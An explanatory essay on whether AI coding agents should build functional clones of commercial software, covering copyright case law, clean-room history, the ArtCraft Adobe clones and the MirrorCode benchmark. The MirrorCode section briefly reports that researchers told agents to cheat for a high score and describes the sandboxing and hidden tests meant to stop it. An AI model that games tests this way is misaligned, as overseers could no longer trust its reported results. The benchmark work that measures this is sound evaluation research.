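# When an AI agent should build a functional clone of commercial software

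## What a functional clone is and what an agent does when asked for one

A functional clone is a program that does what another program does, written without copying its code. Programmers have made such clones for almost as long as companies have sold software. In the 1980s the GNU project rewrote the command-line tools of Unix, AT&T's operating system, so that people could run the same commands without a licence from AT&T. LibreOffice opens, edits and saves Microsoft Word documents, and none of its code comes from Word. Projects like these took groups of programmers years, so a person who disliked the price of a product had no realistic way to get a clone of it.

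A coding agent is an AI model that plans, writes, runs and tests software over many steps with little supervision. After the user types a request, the model repeatedly issues a command or edits a file, reads the result, and picks the next step, for minutes or for days. Somebody who is tired of paying for a program can now ask an agent for a replacement. The provider, the company that supplies the agent and sets its rules, has to decide in advance which of these requests the agent should accept. The agent then has to apply those rules to each user's stated circumstances.

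People disagree about whether an agent should build a functional clone on request. Some think it should, since the law generally lets anyone copy what a program does. Others would allow it only if the agent works from permitted sources and can show that it did. A stricter group thinks an agent should not recreate a specific existing product for someone who does not own it. Still others would have the agent do the work and leave the legal question to the user, who is responsible for the result. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the individual case, most of which the word "clone" does not convey.

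### Clones, copies, ports and counterfeits

A pirated copy is the original program, duplicated or unlocked without the owner's permission. A functional clone may compete with the original just as hard, but it is a new program that a person or agent had to work out how to make.

A port of one's own code starts from source code that the user owns and moves it to another programming language or another kind of machine. This work is routine and common. Banks and government agencies, for example, still run core systems in COBOL, a language from around 1960 that fewer and fewer people can maintain. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for this job. The agent receives the source code of a working program and has to reproduce its behaviour in a different language. Porting somebody else's code can infringe copyright. A line-by-line translation from Java into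 Python may share no lines with the original, but copyright law treats a translation as a version of the original work, for programs as for novels. "Written without copying its code" therefore has to exclude translation too.

A modification changes an existing program but keeps most of it. The licence determines whether this is allowed. Open-source licences permit it, but copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

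A counterfeit misleads buyers about who made it. Its code can be entirely new, so a program can be both a functional clone and a counterfeit. An example is a newly written invoicing program sold under a rival's name and logo. The definition of a functional clone concerns only the code, not what the program looks like, what its maker calls it, or how the maker learned what to build.

### Six sources an agent can work from

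An agent cannot reproduce behaviour it knows nothing about. It can learn how the original software behaves from six sources, which differ greatly in how much they reveal.

An agent has the least to work from when the user only describes the program in words. The user might write that it should send invoices, chase late payers and add up the sales tax, and the agent builds a program that fits that description. The agent never touches the original, so the result resembles it only in the ways the user remembered and took the time to describe.

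Public documentation is more exact. Manuals, help pages and tutorials list the commands, the settings and even the wording of error messages, and sometimes describe how the files are laid out. The text of a manual has its own copyright, but anyone can use the facts in it.

An agent with a working copy of the program can also feed it inputs, record the outputs and infer the rules that connect them. This is one form of reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to learn how it works. Engineers call a program studied this way a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

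The other form of reverse engineering examines the program's code. Much commercial software reaches customers as machine code, which people can hardly read. Decompilation turns it back into something like readable source code. The result lacks the programmers' comments and usually the names they gave variables and functions, but an agent can still follow the program's methods and structure.

The original source code contains the full implementation, including the comments. It may be available to anyone under an open-source licence, or it may have leaked or been taken by an employee.

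The last source is what the model remembers from training. Models learn to program from enormous amounts of existing code, and an agent may reproduce some of it without anyone having supplied it or noticed. Nobody chooses to use this source, and it is hard to detect. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared a version of the model Olmo 3 that had trained on certain code with a version that had not. They prompted both with the signatures of Python functions (a function's name and its inputs) and measured how closely each completed function matched the original in text and in behaviour. They found clear evidence that the exposed model had retained the logic of functions in ways that comparing the text alone would miss. A search for matching lines can therefore find nothing in a program that came partly from memory.

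Companies have long used clean rooms to draw on one of the more revealing sources without copying. One party studies the original and describes what it does, and another, who has never seen the code, writes the new program from that description. An agent fits the second role only if the code was also absent from its training data.

### The laws that bear on a clone

Six bodies of law can apply to a functional clone. The details vary by country, and a clone that is legal under one body of law may violate another.

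- Copyright protects expression, the particular form in which somebody wrote or drew something, and leaves the underlying idea or function free. Source code, icons and artwork are expression; the fact that a program sorts invoices by due date is not.
- A patent covers an invention itself, including some methods that software carries out, usually for twenty years from the application. Someone who writes every line afresh and has never heard of the patent can still infringe it.
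- Trademark law protects names and logos, and also trade dress, the distinctive look of a product that tells buyers who made it. Disputes usually turn on whether buyers are likely to confuse the two products.
- Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, against people who obtain it by theft, breach of confidence or other improper means. Taking apart a product that one has lawfully bought does not normally count as improper.
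- Contract law binds customers to the licence or terms of service that they accepted, and many of these forbid decompilation or the building of a competing product. Such a ban does not always hold: in the European Union it has no force against decompilation that is indispensable for interoperability, the ability of programs to exchange information and to use what they have exchanged.
- Rules against breaking technical locks, such as section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbid people to bypass encryption and other measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Some courts apply them even where no copyright infringement follows, though the statute has a narrow exception for interoperability.

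Trade secret law, contract law and the rules on digital locks mostly concern how the maker of the clone got the information. Patent law concerns what the finished program does, and trademark law concerns what buyers see. Copyright law concerns both the maker's sources and the finished product, because a programmer can copy code from a source and a designer can copy a screen by eye.

### What agents can rebuild today

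The best public evidence on cloning by agents comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do unaided. In each task, an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs are all open source and range from small Unix utilities to interpreters, bioinformatics software, cryptography and compression.

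The agent has execute-only access to the original, so it can run the program with any arguments and read the output but cannot inspect the program itself. Epoch AI also provides the documentation and a set of example tests, and blocks internet access, which stops the agent from looking up the source code or downloading somebody else's library. The agent tries an input, guesses the rule behind the output, writes some code, compares the two programs and starts again. It can also use a scoring tool to check its work against the example tests as often as it wants. In ProgramBench, a similar test, the leading agents spent 23 to 34% of their actions probing the original, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*.

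When the agent submits its code, Epoch AI copies it to a separate environment without the original program, so the agent can't pass by calling the original. Each target has hundreds to thousands of tests. On average, the agent has never seen 34% of them, so a program that only looks up memorised answers fails. The new program must print exactly what the original prints, including error messages, and Epoch AI counts a target as solved only if every test passes. The researchers also explicitly told agents to cheat to get a high score, and none succeeded.

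The result that drew the most attention was a rebuild of gotree, a toolkit for evolutionary trees with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would take between 2 and 17 weeks. The estimate is loose, but even the low end is about 80 working hours. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed one edge case in a little-used command for date annotations.

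Under the benchmark's rule, that single miss leaves gotree unsolved. At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 led with 56% of tasks solved, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 44% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts still typically passed 90% or more of the tests. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes a more generous count from the benchmark's paper. Across all models and runs, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run above 99%. The models struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. The researchers believe that the best models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simple programs such as a calendar utility.

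Accounts differ on whether any model rebuilt the largest programs. The Decoder wrote that every model failed on all of the large targets, but according to the paper, as quoted by Clark, Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, an Apple configuration language with 61,000 lines of code. The paper may count near-perfect versions as successes, as Epoch AI does when it describes gotree, or pkl may be in the middle size class. Large programs also cost more to rebuild. One run on one of the largest targets took 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

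The June scores are best read as a floor, because the models have moved on since then. Epoch AI has also made its leaderboard harder. It now leaves out the small programs, asks for each of the 15 others in two languages, one of them usually the little-used Ada, and allows seven days per attempt, so its scores do not compare directly with those from the launch. Vals AI gives a better idea of the pace, although its benchmark tests ports and not clones. By 29 October 2026 Opus 4.7 had slipped to 26th place there with 43.88%, while the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had 69.83%. (These figures are the average share of hidden tests passed, a softer measure than Epoch AI's.)

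Agents in the Vals AI benchmark can see the source code, yet only one model, Claude Fable 5, had fully reproduced any of the command-line programs, in 6 of 120 migrations. Perfect runs are common in MirrorCode, even though its agents have no source code. The benchmarks use different programs and budgets, so this comparison supports only tentative conclusions. But MirrorCode's agents can check their work against most of the tests as they go, while Vals AI's agents see none of theirs. A good way to check the result may therefore matter as much as access to the code when building an exact clone.

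One reason these results might not carry over to commercial software is that all the targets are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did. The researchers conclude that memorisation did not dominate the results, though they cannot rule out that it helped. They expect agents to be able to rebuild programs whose code no model has seen, as is usual with commercial products.

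A commenter on the launch announcement in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had a different complaint, that the targets are mostly collections of standard functions an agent can build one at a time, and that an agent with the original program, its manual and many example tests works in close to ideal conditions. The second point seems right. A shop owner who wants to stop paying for invoicing software does not have a test suite for it, and somebody would have to write one.

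The larger gap is that MirrorCode covers only command-line programs, which it scores on the text they print. It leaves out everything with windows and buttons, phone apps, games, and hosted services, where most of the program runs on the vendor's machines and the customer sees only a web page. It also leaves out features that depend on other parties, such as a link to a bank or a document that several people edit at once. Most of the software that individuals and small firms pay for falls into one of these groups. For a drawing program or a game, it is unclear what an exact match of the output would mean, and appearance, which hardly matters in a command-line tool, is a large part of the product.

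In MirrorCode, Epoch AI restricted its agents to permitted sources by running them in an environment that contained no others. An agent working for a customer usually has internet access, and it may also have a decompiler and whatever files the customer has put in the folder. Only the provider's rules and the agent's own judgement restrict which of these sources it uses.

### Seven requests

An agent can get that judgement wrong by declining a clone it should have built (a wrongful refusal) or by building one it should not have (wrongful help). Seven requests about invented products help show where the views differ. The first five all concern an invoicing program called Tallybook, so any difference in the answers has to come from something other than the product.

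1. A user has years of records in Tallybook and wants to leave it. They ask for a program that reads Tallybook's files, so that they can carry on elsewhere.
2. A user asks for a program with the same features as Tallybook and a new design.
3. A user asks for the same features with the same screens as Tallybook, and wants to give the program a similar name.
4. A user has a copy of Tallybook and asks the agent to decompile it and rebuild the program from the result. Tallybook's terms forbid decompilation.
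5. A user used to work for the company that makes Tallybook and took a copy of the source code when they left. They ask the agent to rebuild the program from it.
6. A small independent studio has put out a demo of a game that it has not yet released. A user asks the agent to recreate the game from the demo, with new art.
7. A user says that a product is their own and that they have lost its source code. They ask the agent to rebuild it from the program that still runs on their computer, and the agent has only their word for who owns it.

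## The view that agents should build clones because function is free to copy

People who hold the function-is-free view think an agent should accept request 2, for a program with Tallybook's features and a new design, without asking why the user dislikes Tallybook or whether its maker would mind. Nobody owns what a program does, and they argue that lawmakers and judges arranged this deliberately so that rivals could compete and unhappy customers would have alternatives. An agent that declined would in effect give software companies a right that legislatures have refused them.

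Human programmers regularly take jobs cloning commercial software. A large company that dislikes the price of its invoicing software can hire a team to write a replacement, and hardly anyone thinks the team has done something wrong. Agents let a shop owner do the same. If they refuse, they mostly hurt people who could never have paid for a team, while large companies go on copying each other's features.

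All of this depends on what the law actually leaves free, and the cases are less tidy than the slogan.

### Why copyright stops short of function

The rule is older than software. In 1859 Charles Selden published a book explaining a new bookkeeping system, with blank forms whose ruled columns and headings showed a whole period's business on one page or two facing pages. A man named Baker later sold account books that worked in much the same way but arranged the columns differently, and Selden's widow sued him. In *Baker v. Selden* (1880) the US Supreme Court ruled for Baker. It held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system, but only a patent could protect the system itself. The Court added that people were free to use forms like Selden's if the system couldn't be used without them.

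The insistence on a patent makes more sense when one compares how patents and copyrights are obtained. A patent lasts twenty years, and the applicant must first convince an examiner that the invention is new and not obvious. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes something down, and for work by a company's employees it lasts 95 years from publication in the United States. If copyright covered function, a company could hold a monopoly on a way of chasing late payers for most of a century without ever having to show that it was the first to think of it.

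Congress wrote the rule into the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 102(b) denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however a work describes or embodies it. In 1980 Congress also confirmed that copyright covers computer programs, which US law treats as literary works. The two provisions are hard to reconcile because a whole program is both text and procedure, so judges have had to work out which parts copyright protects.

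### From *Whelan* to *Altai*

In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), a federal appeals court gave software broad copyright protection. Elaine Whelan had written Dentalab, a program for running the business side of a dental laboratory. Rand Jaslow, whose family's laboratory had commissioned it, later produced a version for personal computers in another programming language. The court found infringement without identifying any copied lines of code. It treated a program's purpose as its idea, and everything not strictly necessary to that purpose as expression. Dentalab's purpose was to help run a dental laboratory efficiently. Because a program could be organised in many ways to do that, the court treated Whelan's choice of organisation as expression. It compared the two programs' file structures, screens and five important subroutines, and found them too similar.

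Request 2 would be risky under *Whelan*. Tallybook's purpose is to get invoices paid, and nearly everything more specific than that could count as expression, including how it splits its work between billing and reminders.

Another appeals court took a much narrower view in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). Altai had hired a programmer from Computer Associates who brought some of its source code with him and used it in about 30% of an Altai program called OSCAR. Altai's managers learned of this only when Computer Associates sued. Eight other programmers then spent about six months rewriting the affected parts without the old code. Altai accepted that it had to pay for the first version, but Computer Associates argued that the rewrite also infringed because its structure was still too close to the original.

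The judges rejected the reasoning in *Whelan*. They wrote that each subroutine has its own purpose and therefore its own idea, so a program is not a single idea with everything else as expression. They set out a three-step procedure, which most other US appeals courts have since adopted in some form.

### The *Altai* test on request 2

The court begins with abstraction, dividing the original program into levels that range from its general purpose to its individual lines of code. This roughly retraces the designer's work backwards.

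In the next step, filtration, the court removes from each level whatever copyright does not protect. It removes elements needed for efficiency, because if a task has only a few efficient solutions, protecting any of them would mean protecting the task. It also removes elements that follow from outside constraints, including the hardware, compatibility with other programs, the needs of the customers' trade and common programming practice. Finally, it removes anything already in the public domain.

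The last step is comparison. The court decides whether the defendant copied any of what remains, which the *Altai* judges called the "golden nugget", and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole.

The table applies the first two steps to an imagined version of Tallybook.

| Level | What Tallybook has there | What the court filters out | What remains to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
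| Purpose | Getting small firms' invoices paid | All of it, as an idea | Nothing |
| Features | Invoices, reminders, sales-tax totals, sorting by due date | The idea of each feature, and details that tax law or the trade requires | Usually nothing |
| Organisation | Customer and invoice records, and a nightly job that looks for late payers | Whatever efficiency, bank file formats or common practice dictates | An unusual arrangement that the designers chose freely |
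| Text and screens | Labels, reminder letters, help pages, artwork | Plain labels such as "Due date" and the usual fields of a form | The wording of the letters and help pages, and the artwork |
| Code | The lines that Tallybook's programmers wrote | Standard routines, open-source components, lines with only one sensible form | Most of the rest |

Suppose Tallybook grades customers by how promptly they pay, shows the grades as drawings of the weather, and sends bad payers a reminder in rhyme. The clone can grade customers the same way because the grading is an idea, but the drawings and rhymes are expression. The user has asked for a new design, which will replace the drawings, so the agent only has to write its own reminders.

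The code and the organisation need even less attention if the agent worked from the user's description. Copyright forbids copying, so two people who independently write the same thing do not infringe each other's rights. An agent that never saw Tallybook's code could have copied it only from memory. The experiment with Olmo 3 showed that this is possible, but it is unlikely for a commercial product whose code was never public.

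A careless agent could still fail on request 2. If it took "the same features" to include the reminder letters and pasted them in from Tallybook's help pages, it would be copying some of the little material that remains protected after filtration.

In *Altai* itself, the court found almost no protected overlap. The rewritten program contained none of the copied code. Most of the remaining similarities were in the public domain or followed from what the programs had to do. Both programs provided the same list of services because of the operating system they worked with. The judges thought the overall organisation was too simple and obvious to count for much.

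### Menus, programming interfaces and languages

Many clones are useful because something from the original still works in them, such as a user's habits or a company's existing scripts. Their makers have to copy the parts of the original that people and other programs interact with, which is a harder problem that a clone with a new design avoids.

Borland openly copied the menus of Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s. Lotus had 469 commands in more than 50 menus, and users could combine the commands into macros, small programs that automated their work. Borland wrote a rival called Quattro with its own code and menus, then added a mode that reproduced the Lotus menus word for word so that people who switched could keep their macros. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a federal appeals court held that the menus were a "method of operation" under section 102(b), like the buttons on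 a video recorder, and that Borland could copy them. Judge Michael Boudin agreed in a separate opinion that dealt mainly with the users, who had put effort into learning the commands and writing macros. He reasoned that if Lotus owned the menus, that effort would tie users to Lotus even after a better product came along.

Boudin's opinion is probably the best judicial statement of the view that function is free to copy. It also applies well to agents, because the person asking for a clone is usually a user who wants to leave the original product.

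*Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned the interface of Java, a programming language and platform that Oracle acquired when it bought Sun Microsystems. Java comes with thousands of ready-made tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers. Each task has declaring code, which fixes its name and how a programmer calls it, and implementing code, which carries it out. When Google built Android for phones, it wrote its own implementing code but copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code so that Java programmers could use the commands they already knew. The US Supreme Court ruled six to two that this copying was fair use, an exception to copyright that judges assess by weighing four factors.

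On the nature of the work, the majority found that declaring code is closely tied to unprotected ideas and to what programmers have taught themselves, which puts it further from the core of copyright than most code. Google had used the code to build a new platform where programmers could apply old skills. It had taken only 0.4% of the interface's 2.86 million lines, and had taken them so that programmers could use those skills. The jury had also heard evidence that Sun was badly placed to succeed in the smartphone market anyway. The majority thought that enforcing the copyright would harm the public, because Oracle would control what other people could build with a language they already knew.

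The European Union's top court went further in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) and did not rely on an exception. SAS Institute sells statistical software, and its customers write scripts in SAS's own language. World Programming, a British company, wrote a program that runs those scripts, working from the manuals and a licensed copy without seeing SAS's source code. The court held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file format are not forms of expression under the EU's software directive. It reasoned that protecting functionality would let companies monopolise ideas at the expense of technical progress. It left open whether a language or file format might qualify for ordinary copyright as a work in its own right. The English High Court later cleared World Programming's software but found that its manual had copied too much from SAS's manuals.

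SAS also sued in the United States, over the formats for entering commands and the design of its program's output. World Programming responded with evidence that much of this material was standard, factual or already in the public domain. SAS did not show what protected material remained once that was excluded, and its expert had not tried to. In 2023 the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the copyright claim, with one judge dissenting. (SAS had already won a separate US case over its licence terms.) The ruling helps makers of clones in practice, because a company that sues over a similar product may have to identify exactly which shared elements its copyright protects.

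### ArtCraft

All of these disputes involved companies with programmers and lawyers, but at ArtCraft, a small company, one engineer used the same freedom with an agent. On 3 October 2026 its head, Brandon Thomas, posted on X that he had "vibe coded" replacements for seven Adobe applications, meaning that an AI model had written the code under his direction. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It was released on 22 September, according to *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026), so if Thomas used it from the start of the project, the first versions took at most eleven days.

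The seven programs are PhotoCraft (a clone of Photoshop), VectorCraft (Illustrator), FilmCraft (Premiere), LightCraft (Lightroom), EffectCraft (After Effects), DesignCraft (InDesign) and PdfCraft (Acrobat Pro). They are free and run on Windows, macOS and Linux, and their licences let anyone reuse the source code. Leong (2026) points out in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite* that Adobe has never officially supported Linux.

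Thomas said he had met Adobe's "dark pattern 'cancellation fee' one too many times". Customers who left certain annual plans early had to pay half of what remained on the contract. The US government sued Adobe over these fees in 2024. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, Adobe agreed in March 2026 to a $150 million settlement, half in penalties and half in free services for customers, and continued to deny wrongdoing. The case is a strong example for people who think function should be free so that customers can leave.

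The developer promised more than the software could yet do. "We're going to reach 100% parity within a month," Thomas wrote in his announcement, though he conceded on Hacker News that 99% would take months. He also called the programs "super early alpha" there, and promised versions of Microsoft Office, AutoCAD and Solidworks, as Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* adds that a post about the project disappeared from a Reddit forum for Adobe users, where commenters had doubted whether the programs were safe or worked. Thomas's co-founder, Michael Caffrey, was more modest. *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* (Rao, 2026) quotes him as saying the team had been "shocked by how well they actually worked internally" and so decided to release the programs.

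Reviewers found the programs working but unfinished. For Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), Ernie Smith was editing an image within a couple of minutes. The program he used took up tens of megabytes, compared with hundreds for Adobe's. The colour pickers and secondary menus were rough. DesignCraft did not find his fonts until he installed an update, and it would not let him enter a colour by its code, though PhotoCraft did. He could still imagine using DesignCraft to make a small magazine, or to open old files that he would otherwise have to pay Adobe to open.

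Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the suite a few days later and advised most professionals not to switch yet. VectorCraft could handle ordinary drawing jobs. PhotoCraft managed basic and moderate editing but was unreliable with complicated files in PSD, Photoshop's own format, which is a serious fault in a program people would use to exchange files with Photoshop users. EffectCraft and DesignCraft had many of the familiar commands but broke down during professional work. The developers had first based their estimates for PhotoCraft on how many of Photoshop's features it had, but when they estimated its readiness for real work instead, they arrived at about 45%.

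Such a gap is to be expected, since Photoshop doesn't come with the ready-made tests that helped agents rebuild gotree. An agent can copy a list of commands from a manual much faster than it can learn how each command behaves on a damaged file with two hundred layers.

The project has nevertheless kept growing. By late November, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* listed seventeen programs, including a word processor, a spreadsheet and a CAD program, all still labelled as early alpha or in development. TechSpot reports that the company plans to cover some costs by selling access to AI image and video models. Adobe does not appear to have replied publicly or sued. In early November, Walled Culture still wrote about lawsuits as something to expect.

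Guadamuz, who writes about copyright law, would not be surprised to see litigation, but he declines to predict whether Adobe would win because too much about the project is unknown. ArtCraft describes its programs as clean-room work, built from public specifications and from observing how Adobe's products behave. PhotoCraft, for instance, relies on the PSD specification that Adobe publishes. But nobody outside the project knows how much of the code Claude wrote, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny. Guadamuz distinguishes black-box study of a program, which he describes as widespread and often legitimate, from decompilation, which used to take months or years and which AI has made far easier.

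He also observes, correctly, that software rebuilt by decompilation will probably share no code with the original. Supporters of the function-is-free view may read too much into this, because a program can infringe without sharing code. Jaslow's program was in a different language from Whelan's and still infringed, and even under *Altai* a court can compare the detailed organisation of two programs as well as their lines of code.

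Under the *Altai* test, ArtCraft is in a good position on most of what it copied. Layers, masks, curves and timelines are functions that image and video editors have in common, and compatibility dictates how a program reads a PSD file. The screens are harder to defend. According to Tom's Hardware, the creator wanted to keep the familiar layouts as well as the functions, so that people could switch without an adjustment period. This is Boudin's argument about learned habits, and it has force, but the *Lotus* judges treated the screens separately from the menus because users did not need the look of the screens to operate the program. ArtCraft therefore falls between request 2 and request 3, although its product names are its own.

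### The claim that AI makes software copyright moot

Some writers think that arguments about where to draw the line will soon be pointless. The technology writer Glyn Moody argued this in Techdirt's *Can Agentic AI Coding Tools Finally End Copyright For Software*, which responded to a dispute over chardet, a small open-source library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had used Claude Code to rewrite it from scratch and then released the new version under a more permissive licence. Moody reasoned that people value code for what it does, not how it was written, so owning the original is worth very little if an AI model can cheaply produce different code that does the same thing. He predicted that the method would spread to commercial software, and after ArtCraft's launch Walled Culture said the prediction had come true.

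The argument is right that the size of the job, not copyright, stopped people from writing a new Photoshop. Software companies have relied on that obstacle for so long that it is easy to mistake it for a legal right. As rewriting software gets cheaper, they are finding out how little of a product's value the law protects.

Calling copyright "moot" still goes too far, because copyright is why people cannot simply pass around Photoshop itself. That matters as long as the original is better than the clone, and ArtCraft's own estimate is that it is much better. One Techdirt reader also objected that nobody has solved the problem of describing a large program precisely enough to rebuild it, and that good descriptions exist mostly for programs nobody needs to replace. MirrorCode has weakened that objection, since an agent with the running program can work out much of the description for itself,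 but PhotoCraft's troubles suggest that the objection still partly holds. Moody himself expected companies to go on charging for support and for accepting legal responsibility when their software fails.

Walled Culture also concludes that if AI providers restrict this work, users will move to models that anyone can download and run without a provider's rules. This may well happen, but it is a poor reason for an agent to agree to build a clone, because the same reasoning would justify helping with almost anything a less restricted model would do.

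### Objections and replies

The view that function is free to copy depends on firm case law, and two of its best-known victories settle less than they appear to. In one, *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court only assumed that copyright protected the Java interface, then ruled on fair use. The Federal Circuit had earlier held that the interface was protected, and the justices did not say whether that was wrong. Fair use also depends on the facts of each case, and Google had used the declaring code on a new kind of device. The fair use argument would be weaker, on both the purpose of the use and the harm to the market, for a program that runs add-ons written for Tallybook and competes for the same customers on the same computers. The two dissenting justices thought that even Google had badly damaged Oracle's market, noting that Amazon had used the existence of Android to negotiate a 97.5% discount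 on Java for its Kindle readers.

Another limit on *Lotus v. Borland* is that it binds federal courts only in a few north-eastern states and Puerto Rico. When Lotus appealed to the Supreme Court, one justice did not take part and the others split four to four. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place but creates no national precedent. In *Mitel v. Iqtel* (1997), the appeals court in Denver expressly declined to follow *Lotus* and held that a method of operation can contain protected expression.

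Defenders can reasonably reply to both points that most clones do not need these cases. A program with new code and a new design copies neither declaring code nor a menu tree, so its maker can rely on *Altai* and section 102(b) without having to argue fair use. The Denver court disagreed with *Lotus* but still let Iqtel keep using Mitel's command codes, because the codes were either arbitrary and unoriginal or the product of outside constraints. The uncertainty is greatest for clones that have to run other people's scripts or add-ons, and for those the European ruling is clearer than anything in US law.

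The objection that "free to copy" applies only to copyright is harder to answer. In *Baker*, the court held that copyright did not protect function, but it told Selden that he should have sought a patent, which can. In *Altai*, the appeals court ruled that the rewritten program did not infringe copyright, but sent a trade secret claim back for further proceedings. A clone with entirely new code can also infringe by copying too much of what customers see, as the court found of a *Tetris* imitation in *Tetris v. Xio* (2012).

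Supporters of the view reply that none of these laws forbids cloning as such. Each depends on some further fact, like a stolen document or a confusing name, and an agent can watch for that fact without treating every request for a clone as suspect. This works well for names and sources but less well for patents, because an agent cannot tell from the product whether a patent exists. But neither can a human programmer, and people do not usually expect a contractor to search the patent registers before writing an invoicing program. The patent risk has also fallen since *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer is not enough for a patent. Courts have since struck down many patents on business software.

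A critic can accept every case above and still doubt that a legal freedom to copy function tells an agent what to do. When judges left function open, copying it took a lot of work. Altai's eight programmers needed about six months to rewrite part of one program, and the maker of an original could usually count on a lead at least that long. No court has considered whether the rule strikes the right balance when the lead shrinks to days.

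Defenders would say that if the balance has changed, legislatures should adjust it after hearing from both customers and vendors. They would add that an AI provider that quietly refuses makes the decision for everyone, and that it may sell software of its own. They seem right that legislatures should change the rule. Their argument also gives an agent good reason to help by default with requests 1 and 2, where the user wants access to their own records or the same features in a new form. But it doesn't rule out damage from cheap cloning in the meantime, and we would need evidence to know how much there is.

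In request 7, a user claims to own a product and to have lost its source code. Under this view, an agent that rebuilds the program by observing its behavior needs no proof of ownership, because it could do the same for a stranger. The view is much less helpful for requests 4 and 5. Tallybook's stolen source code is expression regardless of what the program does, so the freedom to copy function does not settle whether an agent may open the file.

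## The view that agents should build clones only by a clean process

People who hold the clean-process view agree that anyone may copy what a program does, but they require the agent to learn this from sources it may lawfully use and to keep a record that someone else can check. They would therefore have the agent in request 5 leave Tallybook's stolen source code unopened. They would have it accept request 2 under those conditions, because the manual, a licensed copy and the user's description are enough to build a program with Tallybook's features and a new design.

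They want a record because a finished program rarely shows where it came from. Two invoicing programs may be alike because one programmer copied the other, or because tax law left both programmers little choice. If Tallybook's maker alleges copying, the user needs a way to show which happened. Software companies worked out a method for this in the early 1980s, when they wanted to sell computers that could run the IBM PC's software.

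### The IBM PC clones

IBM built its PC, launched in 1981, mostly from parts that anyone could buy, and Microsoft kept the right to license the operating system to other manufacturers. But IBM owned the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program stored on a chip that started the machine and handled the keyboard, screen and disks. Other programs called it constantly, so a clone needed a BIOS that responded in the same way.

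Some manufacturers just copied the chip. Franklin had done this with Apple's system software, including its bugs and the messages Apple's programmers had hidden in it, and argued in court that copyright did not cover code only a machine could read. A US appeals court rejected the argument in August 1983. *Send in the Clones*, a history of these machines, reports that IBM then went after Corona and Eagle for copying its BIOS, and both gave in at once. Eagle stopped production and wrote a replacement BIOS, according to the Computer History Museum's *Eagle personal computer*.

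Columbia Data Products, which probably sold the first IBM PC clone, avoided such a suit. The Computer History Museum credits the company's engineers with writing an equivalent BIOS without looking at IBM's code. Compaq hired fifteen programmers and kept out anyone who knew the IBM BIOS, whom it regarded as "dirty". The team worked out by trial and error what each of the thirty biggest PC applications needed the BIOS to do. Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator were the most difficult.

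Phoenix Technologies, which began licensing a BIOS to other manufacturers in 1984, split the work between two groups. IBM had printed the source code of its BIOS in a technical reference manual, so a programmer who had read the manual was as much of a risk as a former IBM employee. The first group studied the manual and wrote a specification that listed the routines, how programs called them and what each had to return. The second group, who wrote the code from that specification, had never seen the manual and had mostly worked with a different make of processor. Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026) reports that the $290,000 licence came with insurance against copyright suits, so an insurer evidently trusted the procedure. Phoenix also had a copyright in its BIOS, and Tech Monitor reported that the company won an injunction against a Toronto firm that had copied it.

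Hackaday repeats a popular story that IBM sued Phoenix Technologies and lost. The story is probably false, and Phoenix's clean room was probably never tested in court. The story comes without a court, date or case name, and History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* describes the clean room as a defence against suits that Phoenix expected. According to Tech Monitor, IBM did settle a legal dispute with a different company, Phoenix International, which traded in remanufactured memory. The similar name may have caused some of the confusion. Tech Monitor also reported that IBM later chose Phoenix Technologies to license IBM's own BIOS to other manufacturers.

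### *NEC v. Intel*

In *NEC v. Intel* (1989), a court weighed clean-room evidence even though NEC had not developed its product in a clean room. Intel claimed that NEC had copied the microcode in Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors. Microcode is the low-level code inside a chip that carries out each instruction. NEC's engineer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's. For the trial, NEC had another engineer write a third version from the hardware specifications, without seeing either company's microcode.

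Tech Monitor reported that NEC thought the third version very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. Judge William Gray found the experiment compelling because if an engineer who had never seen Intel's microcode wrote something so close to it, much of the resemblance was probably due to the hardware. He ruled that copyright covers microcode but that NEC had not infringed. According to Tech Monitor, he also held that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by allowing chips to be distributed without a copyright notice. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* reported that Intel still claimed a victory because the ruling confirmed that microcode could be copyrighted.

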